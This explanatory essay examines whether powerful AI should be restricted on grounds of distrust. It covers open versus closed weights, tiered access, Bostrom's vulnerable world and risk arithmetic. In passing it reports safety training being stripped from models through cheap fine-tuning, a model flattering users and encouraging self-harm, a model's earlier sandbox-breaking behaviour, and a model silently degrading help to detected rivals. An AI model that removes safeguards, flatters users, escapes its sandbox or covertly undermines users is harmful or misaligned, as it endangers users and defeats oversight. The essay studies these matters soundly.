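# Should access to powerful AI be restricted because people cannot be trusted with it?

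## What does it mean to restrict access to powerful AI?

Restricting access to AI means limiting who can use an AI model, what the model will do for its users, or who can build a similar one. The dispute is mostly about frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. A company that has trained one can keep it in-house, sell the public access to it, or post it online for anyone to download.

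A common argument for restricting access to powerful AI is that if everyone had it, some individuals, groups and governments would abuse it. Opponents answer that the same distrust should apply to the people restricting access, and that wide access spreads benefits, helps defenders and keeps power from concentrating in a few hands. Much of the disagreement depends on what a developer hands over when it releases a model, so this section starts there.

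### Weights, safeguards and the missing undo button

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Producing them takes enormous computing power, but copying them takes almost none.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else sends requests to the developer's service or an approved host. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and change them. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper: some companies control your dealings with the helper, and others let you take it home.

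An "open-weight" release includes less than an "open source" one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. This hardly limits misuse, because the weights alone are enough to repurpose a model.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers build some into the model's weights by training it to refuse. Others operate outside the model, such as filters that check requests and answers, or staff who watch accounts for signs of abuse. Claude Fable 5.2 is the public version of the strongest model from the American company Anthropic. Its filters block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, and a weaker model answers the blocked requests instead, according to Help Net Security's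 *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Account monitoring catches some of what filters miss. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts after finding uses of Claude that could support biological weapons development, which it could do partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees.

Almost none of this survives the release of weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that a user who holds the model can simply switch off any filter that came with it, and that no central party can monitor what the user does. The trained refusals do travel with the weights, but further training can remove them, and cheaply. Among the experiments that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews is one in which researchers undid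 the safety training of a large Llama 2 model, from Meta, for under $200 of computing. (The same review describes researchers stripping protections from a closed model through the developer's own customisation service, so closed safeguards are no guarantee either. The difference is that a developer can close that hole once it learns of it.)

Cappos calls safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless", which is a little too strong, because a developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues cite work in which such filtering significantly reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, though another team found one version of the method ineffective. Casper and colleagues write that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make this onerous.

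Keeping a model closed also lets its developer withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. If testers had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year, the company could have published a corrected version and asked people to use it, but it could not have changed or withdrawn the copies already on other people's machines. Casper and colleagues, who draw this contrast, put the model's downloads at over 3 million a month. Licences don't make up for this lack of control. Meta's terms forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues recount allegations that they were used for Chinese military purposes.

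### The range of access

There are several levels of access between a model that only its developer can use and one that anyone can download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats access as a spectrum and ties each position on it to what the developer can still do after release: update filters, cut off a user, watch for misuse, or shut the system down.

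| Level of access | Who is shut out | Who can still intervene after release |
|---|---|---|
| Secret internal use | Everyone outside the developer | The developer alone; outsiders may not know the model exists |
| Government and vetted partners only | The public and nearly all organisations | The developer, and any government with a hand in the arrangement |
| Trusted access | Anyone who does not apply, or who fails the vetting | The developer, which can withdraw approval from a single user |
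| Public use with safeguards | Banned users from the model; everyone from the blocked tasks | The developer, or a government that orders it to act |
| Open weights | Only people without the computing power to run the model | Nobody, for copies already downloaded; hosting sites can stop offering new ones |

Anthropic occupied three of these positions in 2026. It first gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to the partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that there were about 50 partner organisations in April, with about 150 more to follow across more than 15 countries. By November, organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for its successor, Mythos 5.2, while the general public got Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable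 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model. Help Net Security reports that business customers outside the vetting programme had partial access to Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans code for security flaws.

A developer can start by giving a few partners access to a model, watch what happens, and widen access later. It can also narrow access again, but only until it publishes the weights. This is why Casper and colleagues count staged deployment, a period of partial access before full release, among the few safety tools that make sense for open-weight models.

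Whether narrow access is safe depends on who has it, so the table does not rank the arrangements by safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a July 2026 company post that the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry. Hardly anyone would have access to such a model.

### Using a model, getting its help, building one

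Restricting access can also mean three different things, any of which can be done without the others. A developer can limit who may use a model, or let everyone use it but limit what it will do for them. A developer or a government can also limit who is able to build a comparable model.

Anthropic used all three when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, as described in iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. Only selected organisations could use Mythos 5. Anyone could use Fable 5, but questions that triggered its filters on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity went to a weaker model. Another filter targeted large-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities cheaply. A further measure made Fable 5 less useful to anyone it detected building a rival frontier system, without notifying them.

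Different restrictions affect different people. Limits on who may use a model exclude people who lack the right employer or credentials, and limits on building models affect rival companies and states. Limits on what a model will do affect everyone who asks about a sensitive subject, most of whom presumably have ordinary reasons. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's filters conservatively, acknowledging that they would catch harmless requests, and expected them to trigger in under 5% of sessions. Developers can reduce this burden to some degree. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the version before it, and the company judged its protection just as robust, according to Help Net Security.

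Restrictions on building AI and restrictions on using it also address different kinds of distrust. Someone who fears a malicious individual has reason to care about vetting and filters, while someone who fears a hostile government may care far more about who can build. In the same post for Anthropic, Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models but supports limits on selling advanced chips to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. These positions are consistent if building and using are treated as separate questions, because a government that trains its own model does not need anybody's permission to use it.

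### Why "open or closed" is too crude

In their proposal, Özcan and colleagues object to the habit of treating release as a yes-or-no question, partly because the label "open-weight" covers very different models. Among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in mid-2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. Size is only a rough proxy for capability, but a rule that treats a small, cheap model and a near-frontier one alike will be too strict for the first or too lax for the second.

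They propose that models should be more open the safer they are shown to be. Most models would remain open to all. A model that crosses a defined danger threshold but has clear scientific value would go only to credentialed researchers, who could download it through a verified-access programme like those that already control sensitive genetic and medical data. Others could work in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can experiment with the model without holding its weights. They also accept that some models may become too capable to be safe at any tier of openness, in which case most of the world would go without them.

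The medical comparison is helpful up to a point. Verified download still gives researchers a full copy of the weights, and one careless or dishonest researcher can permanently turn a restricted release into an open one. The sandbox avoids this weakness but gives researchers less freedom. The scheme also needs somebody to set the thresholds. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for doing so, and they describe one developer flagging serious weapons risks in a closed model while another openly released a model with higher general benchmark scores. Tiers describe access better than "open" and "closed" do, but they do not settle who belongs in which tier or who gets to decide.

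### How the dispute began

The argument took its present shape in December 2015, when a group including Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI as a non-profit research company. Its founding statement held that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and should be spread widely. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, both quote the words "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", but the version on the company's website, OpenAI (2015), omits "safely". Since then, the two sides have more or less been arguing about whether safety should limit how widely AI is distributed.

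The journalist Steven Levy asked the founders whether they would be empowering Dr. Evil if he used the technology. Altman answered that most humans are good and that humanity's collective force contains the bad ones. He said many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way, whereas nothing could counteract a single, vastly more powerful AI if it went wrong or fell into Dr. Evil's hands. His answer combines a claim about people, that most of them are decent, with a claim about technology, that a decent majority can stop a malicious few who have the same tool. The claim about technology could be false even if the claim about people is true.

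Scott Alexander (2015) attacked the second in *Should AI Be Open?*, a blog essay published within a week. He imagined the elites of the 1920s so afraid of one nation monopolising the atomic bomb that they invent a bomb anyone can make from car parts and post the instructions to every household. In his story, the world ends within a week because a botched attempt to make the bomb destroys half the planet.

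Nobody in that story has to be evil, and Alexander's main fear about AI was carelessness. He thought advanced AI might improve very suddenly and be hard to control, in which case publishing everything would let "the most careless person in the world" set the pace. He thought it would almost be good news if a villain could control such a system. But he accepted that if AI quickly became more powerful than armies while remaining obedient, Dr. Evil would be a real danger and open research would arm him. He also conceded that OpenAI's approach made the most sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control. The two sides disagreed more about how AI would turn out than about human nature.

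Court records reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) show that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, emailed the essay to Musk on 2 January 2016. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that the company need not share the science. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in its defence when Musk sued. Within a month of OpenAI's founding, its leaders were privately distinguishing between letting people use AI and sharing how to make it.

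By 2026, governments had become involved in the dispute. In June, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Customers regained access about three weeks later. In July, the Trump administration was considering action against open models after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to matching the best American models, and dozens of companies signed a letter urging the administration to hold off, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

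### The two positions

The strongest case for restriction does not depend on most people being untrustworthy. A powerful enough model lets one person do harm that once took an army or a laboratory. Among billions of people, a few will want to do that harm, others will do it by accident, and nobody can reliably identify them beforehand. Most people's decency would not undo the deaths that these few could cause. A developer can widen access later, but it cannot take back model weights once it has released them. So the most dangerous capabilities should stay with people who have shown that they can be trusted with them, at least until defences are ready.

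Advocates of open access argue that if people cannot be trusted with powerful AI, giving it to only a few of them is the worst response. In their view, restriction leaves the dangerous technology in existence and puts it in the hands of people who are no better than the rest and have fewer equals to check them. Everyone else loses the medicine, learning and income it could have brought, as well as the means to defend themselves against whoever gets access anyway. Restrictions are also harder to reverse than they seem, because people who gain power by controlling access have every reason to keep others out.

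## How does distrust of people become an argument for restricting access?

Spelled out in full, the argument from distrust has six premises and a conclusion.

1. A powerful enough AI model lets one person, or a small group, cause enormous harm.
2. In any large population, a few people would cause that harm if they could, on purpose or by mistake.
3. Nobody can reliably pick these people out beforehand, or stop them once they have the model.
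4. Everyone else, using the same model, cannot reliably prevent the harm or repair it.
5. Restricting access would make the harm much less likely.
6. Avoiding the harm is worth more than everything the restriction costs.

Therefore, access to models that powerful should be restricted.

The argument does not assume that most people are bad, but it does conflict with Sam Altman's hope that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, which amounts to rejecting premise 4.

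Premise 5 is easy to overlook, but it is true only if the people who lose access cannot get something as good elsewhere, and only if the people who keep access are less dangerous than those who lose it. The conclusion covers only models that fit premise 1, so someone could accept every step and still want weaker models to be freely available for download.

### Three meanings of "people cannot be trusted"

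The phrase can mean that humanity as a whole is morally rotten, that a few people are dangerous, or that decent people make mistakes.

Philosophers call the judgement on humanity as a whole misanthropy. *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy* (Kidd, 2021) defines it as "systematic condemnation of the moral character of humankind as it has come to be". Kidd builds on David Cooper's *Animals and Misanthropy* (2018), which describes misanthropy as a critical verdict on human life or humankind collectively, on the grounds that moral and other failings run all through the way people live. A misanthrope need not hate anybody. Jonathan Swift detested "that animal called man" but heartily loved individuals such as John, Peter and Thomas. A misanthrope also doesn't need a theory of human nature, since people could be decent by nature and still live atrociously.

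To justify a verdict on everyone, the misanthrope has to show that human failings are ubiquitous (found nearly everywhere) and entrenched (not removable by a little moral effort). Otherwise a critic can admit the failings but blame them on psychopaths, or on abnormal conditions such as civil war, a response Kidd calls a confinement strategy.

The minority argument is that a few dangerous people are enough to make wide access unsafe. It looks very much like a confinement strategy, because someone who makes it blames only those few people. So the argument is not a milder form of misanthropy, and a person who thinks well of humanity can consistently hold it.

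Misanthropy would be an awkward basis for restricting access. If greed and cruelty are nearly everywhere, they are also in the companies and ministries that would decide who gets the model. And a person could have all the failings that misanthropes usually list, such as wastefulness, envy and indifference to animals, without ever wishing to poison a city. Kidd and Morgan (2023), in *Why Misanthropy?*, discuss "quietist" misanthropes, who distrust ambitious moral projects partly because these projects bring out people's hubris and self-righteousness. Such a misanthrope might well oppose a powerful agency that licenses AI.

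The argument from error requires even weaker assumptions than the minority argument, because it works if nobody is malicious. Scott Alexander's story of the botched car-parts bomb is an argument from error. In practice, a background check may catch someone with a violent record, but it will not catch a conscientious researcher who has misjudged a risk.

### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the best-known version of the minority argument. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (partly harmful). Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We cannot put a ball back, because we cannot un-invent a technology.

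Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Real nuclear weapons require material that is very hard to produce, but he imagines a world in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough to make one. In this scenario, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, sees the danger and tries to keep the discovery secret. He cannot persuade many colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. A government ban on nuclear physics also fails, because physicists try to guess the reason for it and some guess correctly. Eventually extortionists, nihilists and people who are merely curious start destroying cities. Bostrom argues that we avoided this because bombs happened to be hard to make, not because people were wise.

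The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition, roughly the present one, has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
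- **Limited global governance.** The world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

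Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but adds that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

The more damage each use of a technology does, the harder it can be to use and still count as a black ball. Suppose a team of five semi-skilled people needs a year to build one small, bulky nuclear device. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive in that world. If the same team could spend the year making a biological agent that could kill billions, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one team has to succeed. So a model can satisfy premise 1 even if it takes some skill to use as a weapon.

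Easy nukes are one of several dangers Bostrom describes, and not all of the others are reasons to keep technology from the public. Millions of ordinary people might each do slight damage that adds up, as with greenhouse gases. A technology might also give governments a strong reason to strike first, and Bostrom lists AI among those that could. If a government reserved such a technology for itself, that would not reduce the danger of a first strike and might increase it.

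Bostrom considers four kinds of remedy:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change people's motives, so that no large population with the usual human range of motives exists.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

Nick Bostrom thinks a complete halt to technology is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He also thinks changing people's motives would help little. He estimates that halving the number of people who would destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10%.

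Suppose a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people. Suppose also that nobody knows where the true figure lies between a million and all eight billion people alive, and that each tenfold step in that range is equally likely. Halving the number of malicious people then saves civilisation only if the old number was just enough to devastate it and the new number is just too few. The range covers nearly four tenfold steps and a halving covers about 0.3 of one, so the risk falls by roughly 8%. Halving the number of people with access would reduce the risk by about as little. If the danger is of this sort, only very deep cuts in either number make much difference.

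That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom considers them the only general solution, though he acknowledges that the surveillance they require is a drawback. Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, likewise see no way to stop catastrophes by small groups without drastically more surveillance, which they fear would lead to totalitarianism.

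Bostrom sees restricting access as a partial measure. It works well when a dangerous act requires something scarce, but fails when the ingredients are already widely available. If a new biological technique at first needs a specialised laboratory, screening the staff could reduce the danger for a few years while people build other defences. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that people would not need to own the machines. A closed AI model is similar, since people can use it through the company that runs it without having their own copy.

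### Is harming easier than helping?

The moral philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu had already made a similar argument in 2008. Harris (2010) quotes it in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* in order to attack it. Persson and Savulescu claimed that causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good, and that as science advances, small groups and even individuals become able to harm millions. Even if only a tiny fraction of humanity is immoral enough to want this, they argued, a population of billions is bound to contain some who do. They thought nobody would soon be able to improve human morality enough to prevent such harm, and concluded that scientific progress makes things worse in one respect. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) expected perhaps millions of people to gain the power to destroy life on Earth this century, and named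 AI among the means.

The distinctive claim is that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them, and this bears directly on premise 4. Persson and Savulescu point out that most drivers could kill several people on any given day, but hardly ever have the chance to save as many. The deeper reason they give is that a person stays alive only while countless conditions all hold, so removing any one of them is enough to kill. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if you take away one card.

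Harris called the claim "totally implausible" and gave two counterexamples. On a flight to Detroit in December 2009, passenger Jasper Schuringa overpowered a man who was trying to set off a bomb, and probably saved all 290 people on board within minutes. Smallpox vaccination saved lives on the same scale as the disease had taken them. Persson and Savulescu replied that a rescuer has to be lucky enough to be near a threat, while a killer can act almost anywhere. They added that the smallpox campaign took ten years and had to reach every country.

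They seem to be right on the narrow question, but premise 4 is about whether defenders can stop attackers. Schuringa only had to make the bomb fail, not create as much good as the bomber could have destroyed. Similarly, a society can be fairly good at preventing massacres even if it is very bad at producing benefits to match one. The house of cards example shows why attackers have an advantage once they reach the table, but not how often they reach it.

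Harris also complained that his opponents treated wickedness as the whole problem. He cited the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have global village idiots, and that one could be too many. Persson and Savulescu conceded that incompetence and negligence might be as dangerous as malice. Harris's remaining objection, to premise 6, is that holding back scientific progress until people become better would let people die every day from diseases that faster progress might have cured.

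Persson and Savulescu favour moral enhancement over restriction. They want research into drugs, genetic changes and other biological means of making people more altruistic and just. But in a later essay, *Unfit for the future*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) add that if we must possess such formidable power, it should go only to people who are "both morally enlightened and adequately informed", which would be a demanding restriction on access. They admit that the people who develop moral enhancement will be the same flawed people who need it. Whoever judged moral enlightenment would be flawed too.

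### The arithmetic of a small minority

"There are bound to be some" is a claim about probability, and a short formula makes it exact. Let N be the number of people with access to a tool, p the share of them who try to cause a disaster with it in a given year, and q the chance that an attempt succeeds. The chance that a randomly chosen person causes a disaster that year is pq, so the chance that this person does not is 1 − pq. If people act independently, the chance that none of the N people does is (1 − pq)^N. The chance of at least one disaster in the year is therefore

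1 − (1 − pq)^N

The numbers in this table are invented. They show how the formula behaves and are not estimates of any real danger.

| Invented case | N | p | q | Expected disasters a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide access | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1% | 1 | 63% |
| Wide access, attempts ten times less likely to succeed | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 0.1 | about 10% |
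| Access for a small group | 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1% | 0.0001 | about 0.01% |

The minority argument is most persuasive in the first row. Only one person in 10 million ever tries to cause a disaster, and 99 attempts in 100 fail, but a disaster in any given year is still more likely than not.

When pq is tiny, the result depends almost entirely on the product of N, p and q, so a tenfold cut in N lowers the risk about as much as a tenfold cut in p or q. Restricting access looks so effective in the table because it cuts N by a factor of 10,000, and few safeguards could cut q by that much. A 10% yearly chance adds up to about 63% over ten years, so the safeguards in the second row mostly delay the disaster rather than prevent it. The small group's risk over the same ten years is about 0.1%.

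The comparison overstates the benefit of restriction because the last row leaves out everyone who lost access, some of whom will still try with whatever tools they have. Suppose, as another invented figure, that an attempt without the AI model succeeds 0.5% of the time instead of 1%. Restricting access then lowers the yearly chance from 63% to about 39%, which is still far above 0.01%. Restriction can remove only the uplift, the amount by which the model raises the chance of success above what people could manage without it. If the uplift is small, restriction achieves little, even if the minority is frightening.

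The small group may also differ from the public. Good vetting would lower p within it, but people who plan to do harm have more reason than most to apply, lie on the form or steal a password, which would raise p.

The formula also fails for several other reasons, one of which is that people copy each other. Bostrom expects that after one attack with an easily made nuclear weapon, the idea would be on everyone's mind and more people would act on it. Copying can raise p, and it also makes disasters cluster. If disasters averaged one a year but always came in clusters of ten, the chance of any in a given year would drop to about 10%, but the bad years would be far worse.

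The formula also counts only individuals, but some of the most dangerous attackers have been organisations. Bostrom's examples are Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons. A group can pool money and skills, which raises its chance of success, though each extra member also raises the risk that someone will reveal the plan.

Detection, however, reduces the risk. An attempt may take months, and police or the developer may notice it in that time. Fear of getting caught deters some people, though by definition not the apocalyptic residual. A failed attempt can also put defenders on guard, which lowers q for later attempts.

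Finally, having access to a tool is different from being able to do harm with it. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) recounts the views of Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, who thought a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to make for anyone who had the nuclear material. People have not made bombs at home because nobody knows an easy way to produce that material and a treaty controls its distribution. Skill matters as well, so strictly one should multiply each person's p by that person's q and add up the results. If the people who most want to do harm tend to be the least capable, multiplying the averages overstates the danger. Their lack of skill protects others less if AI helps the least capable most.

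### When nobody means any harm

The same mathematics applies to honest mistakes. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all care only about the common good, and any one of whom can take a step that affects everybody. Each member judges independently whether the step would do more good than harm, so a harmful step goes ahead if even one member misjudges it. If each of N members has a chance p of misjudging, the chance that somebody acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 100 members and a 1% chance of error each, that is about 63%.

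A group can take a harmful step even if none of its members is biased. In one version of the model, the true value of the step is −1, and each member's estimate has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each member then has about a 16% chance of thinking the step worthwhile, and in a group of four, the chance that someone takes it is about 50%. The most optimistic member decides the outcome, and that member's estimate tends to be further from the truth in larger groups, even though the average opinion of a large group tends to be more accurate than one person's.

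Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits but had not. They also cite *The Progressive*, an American magazine whose staff worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the 1970s and published it to protest nuclear secrecy. Four governments are thought to have known the mechanism already, and each had kept it secret. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the magazine was wrong to publish.

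For AI, the N in this argument is mainly the number of developers who could release a dangerous model, not the number of users. If several companies have comparable models and all but one think publishing the weights is too risky, the remaining company decides for everyone by publishing its own, and the decision can't be reversed.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to lift the unilateralist's curse. Members of a group can share their evidence, or defer to a law, an institution or a majority vote. They can also discount their own enthusiasm, since if nobody else wants to act, they have probably overestimated the benefits. In the model, even letting the tallest member decide removes most of the damage. The tallest member is no wiser than the rest, but the group makes one decision instead of a hundred. So a restriction could reduce honest mistakes even if the people in charge of it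 were no better than anyone else. This partly answers critics who say they would be no better, but the model leaves out self-interest, so it doesn't cover decision-makers who stand to gain from their choices.

The curse also works in reverse when any one member can block a step, because the most pessimistic member then decides. If a hundred agencies each had to approve a harmless model, and each independently had a 1% chance of wrongly refusing, at least one would block it 63% of the time.

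Some historical cases count against the advice to conform. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much recognised progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries wanted to stop them, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, adds Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. It argues that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already hold people back more than enough, so anyone who wants to stop an action should point to specific harms. This seems right for most decisions, but the essay allows that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution. It argues that altruists seldom act alone in such cases because the harms are widely understood. This is less reassuring for a new AI model, because developers may disagree about its harms.

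### Does the logic survive its critics?

In 2018, when Bostrom released the paper, the economist Robin Hanson wrote in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that many people in technology believed small groups were becoming able to do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes and computers, but that he had yet to see a data series showing it. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, one of the philosophers who described the unilateralist's curse, who had found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors. Sandberg found that the lethality of weapons rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but that a nuclear weapon was about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and that the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

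This is a good objection to anyone who says the danger is already visible in the record. It is weaker against Bostrom, who worries about a technology that nobody has invented yet. In 1945, nobody could have predicted Hiroshima from a data series on explosives. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said the atomic bomb would never go off and that he spoke as an expert in explosives.

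Hanson also worried that extreme cases make bad law. We can imagine unlikely catastrophes that stronger control would have prevented and others that it would have caused, and it is very hard to weigh them against each other. He objected that Bostrom looked for new benefits of governance without looking as hard for new dangers. Bostrom had acknowledged that his paper would hardly discuss the downsides, so it gives a reason for control but doesn't show that control would be better on balance. The argument from distrust doesn't show this either if it stops at premise 5.

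Nielsen is more sympathetic to Bostrom. He contrasts the vulnerable world with a "Friendly World", in which capabilities that make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even under present governance. For him, the central question is whether there could be "recipes for ruin", which are simple, cheap and nearly ungovernable instructions for catastrophe. He thinks many technology enthusiasts assume, without arguing for it, that we live in a Friendly World.

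He also points out that nobody can test the hypothesis in the ordinary way, because it concerns all possible future technologies, most of which no one will ever examine, and the only decisive experiment would be a disaster. Whether something is a recipe for ruin also depends partly on its surroundings. Fire is far less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building laws, and whether a germ causes a pandemic depends on people's immunity. Better defences can therefore make a world less vulnerable without any restrictions, if they come in time. Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but hesitates over Bostrom's remedy and suspects there are other solutions.

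### What only evidence can settle

The formula shows that a very small share of a very large population can be enough, but not that the actual share is large enough. The result is extremely sensitive to the inputs. If p and q in the first row of the table are each made ten times smaller, the yearly chance of disaster falls from 63% to about 1%, and if each is made ten times larger, disaster is practically certain. Both sets of numbers might seem reasonable to someone guessing without data.

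It is hard to doubt that somebody would do great harm, but only studies of real attackers can show how many people would, how persistently they would try and how competent they are. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, but he offers no data for the figure. Experiments that compare people working with and without AI can test whether it gives such people much uplift. Researchers have to study each field separately to find out whether defenders with the same tools can keep up, since the answer for computer security may not hold for biology. Premise 5 depends on how long rivals take to build a comparable model, and how often approved users leak or abuse the one they have.

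Premise 6 also depends on evidence about what people do with AI and what they lose without it. But two people could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about the premise, because one might give up many ordinary benefits to avoid a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and the other might not.

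## How many people would do great harm if they could?

Premise 2 of the argument from distrust is about the worst few people in a large population, but people often argue about it as if it were about the average person. Evidence that ordinary people are decent counts against misanthropy and suggests that defenders will have plenty of help, but it cannot show that nobody would poison a city.

### How ordinary people behave

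In one of the largest tests of everyday honesty, published in *Science* in 2019, Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal, David Tannenbaum and Christian Zünd studied whether people would return lost wallets. They used 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries, according to the news site Silicon Canals. An assistant handed each wallet to an employee at a place such as a bank or a hotel, claimed to have found it, and left. The researchers then waited to see whether the employee emailed the owner.

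When the wallet held no money, 40% of people reported it. When it held a small sum, 51% did, and money made people more likely to report the wallet in 38 of the 40 countries, according to the University of Michigan. When it held about $94, 72% did. The researchers tried this larger sum in only three countries, so the difference between 51% and 72% overstates its effect. The Economist puts the effect at about ten percentage points over the smaller sum.

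Most of the 299 Americans the team surveyed had expected the opposite, that people would be more likely to keep a fuller wallet. Many academic economists made the same mistake, according to the University of Zurich. Cohn's explanation for the result is that people care more about seeing themselves as honest than about a quick gain. The forecasters misjudged the effect of temptation, but they didn't necessarily underestimate how honest people are, since nobody emailed about six in ten of the empty wallets.

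The experiment probably understates honesty in some ways and overstates it in others. An employee who kept the wallet safe behind the counter but never wrote to the owner counted as not reporting it. But Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, points out that the assistant had visibly decided not to keep the money, which may have prompted the employee to be honest too. In a similar study from 1948, people were alone when they found the wallets.

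People also behave better in disasters than films suggest. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center in Ohio in 1963, spent much of his career showing that mass panic is rare and that survivors do much of the early rescue work. After the London bombings of July 2005, the psychologist John Drury and his colleagues collected survivors' accounts, many of which described strangers helping each other, often while fearing for their own lives.

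YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026) asked American adults to imagine that everyone in the world privately presses a blue or a red button. If more than half press blue, everyone lives, and if fewer than half do, only those who pressed red live. Red guarantees your own survival, yet 64% chose blue and 19% chose red. But respondents risked nothing by choosing blue in a poll, and red is not a malicious choice, since nobody dies if everyone presses it.

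This kind of decency depends partly on circumstances. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on history's worst mass killings, notes that the followers of murderous movements are often ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty. Average behavior would also still look excellent if 999,999 people in a million would return the wallet and one would release a plague.

### Do surveys reveal the dangerous few?

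In *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) asked people fairly directly whether they wanted to see everything destroyed. They describe a wish to tear down the established order and start again, and link it to people who crave status and feel that they are losing it. Across eight American surveys with 10,921 respondents in total, people rated their agreement with statements including "I think society should be burned to the ground" and one about an occasional urge to destroy beautiful things. Most disagreed. In the survey that established the scale, the average score was 0.17 on a range from 0 to 1.

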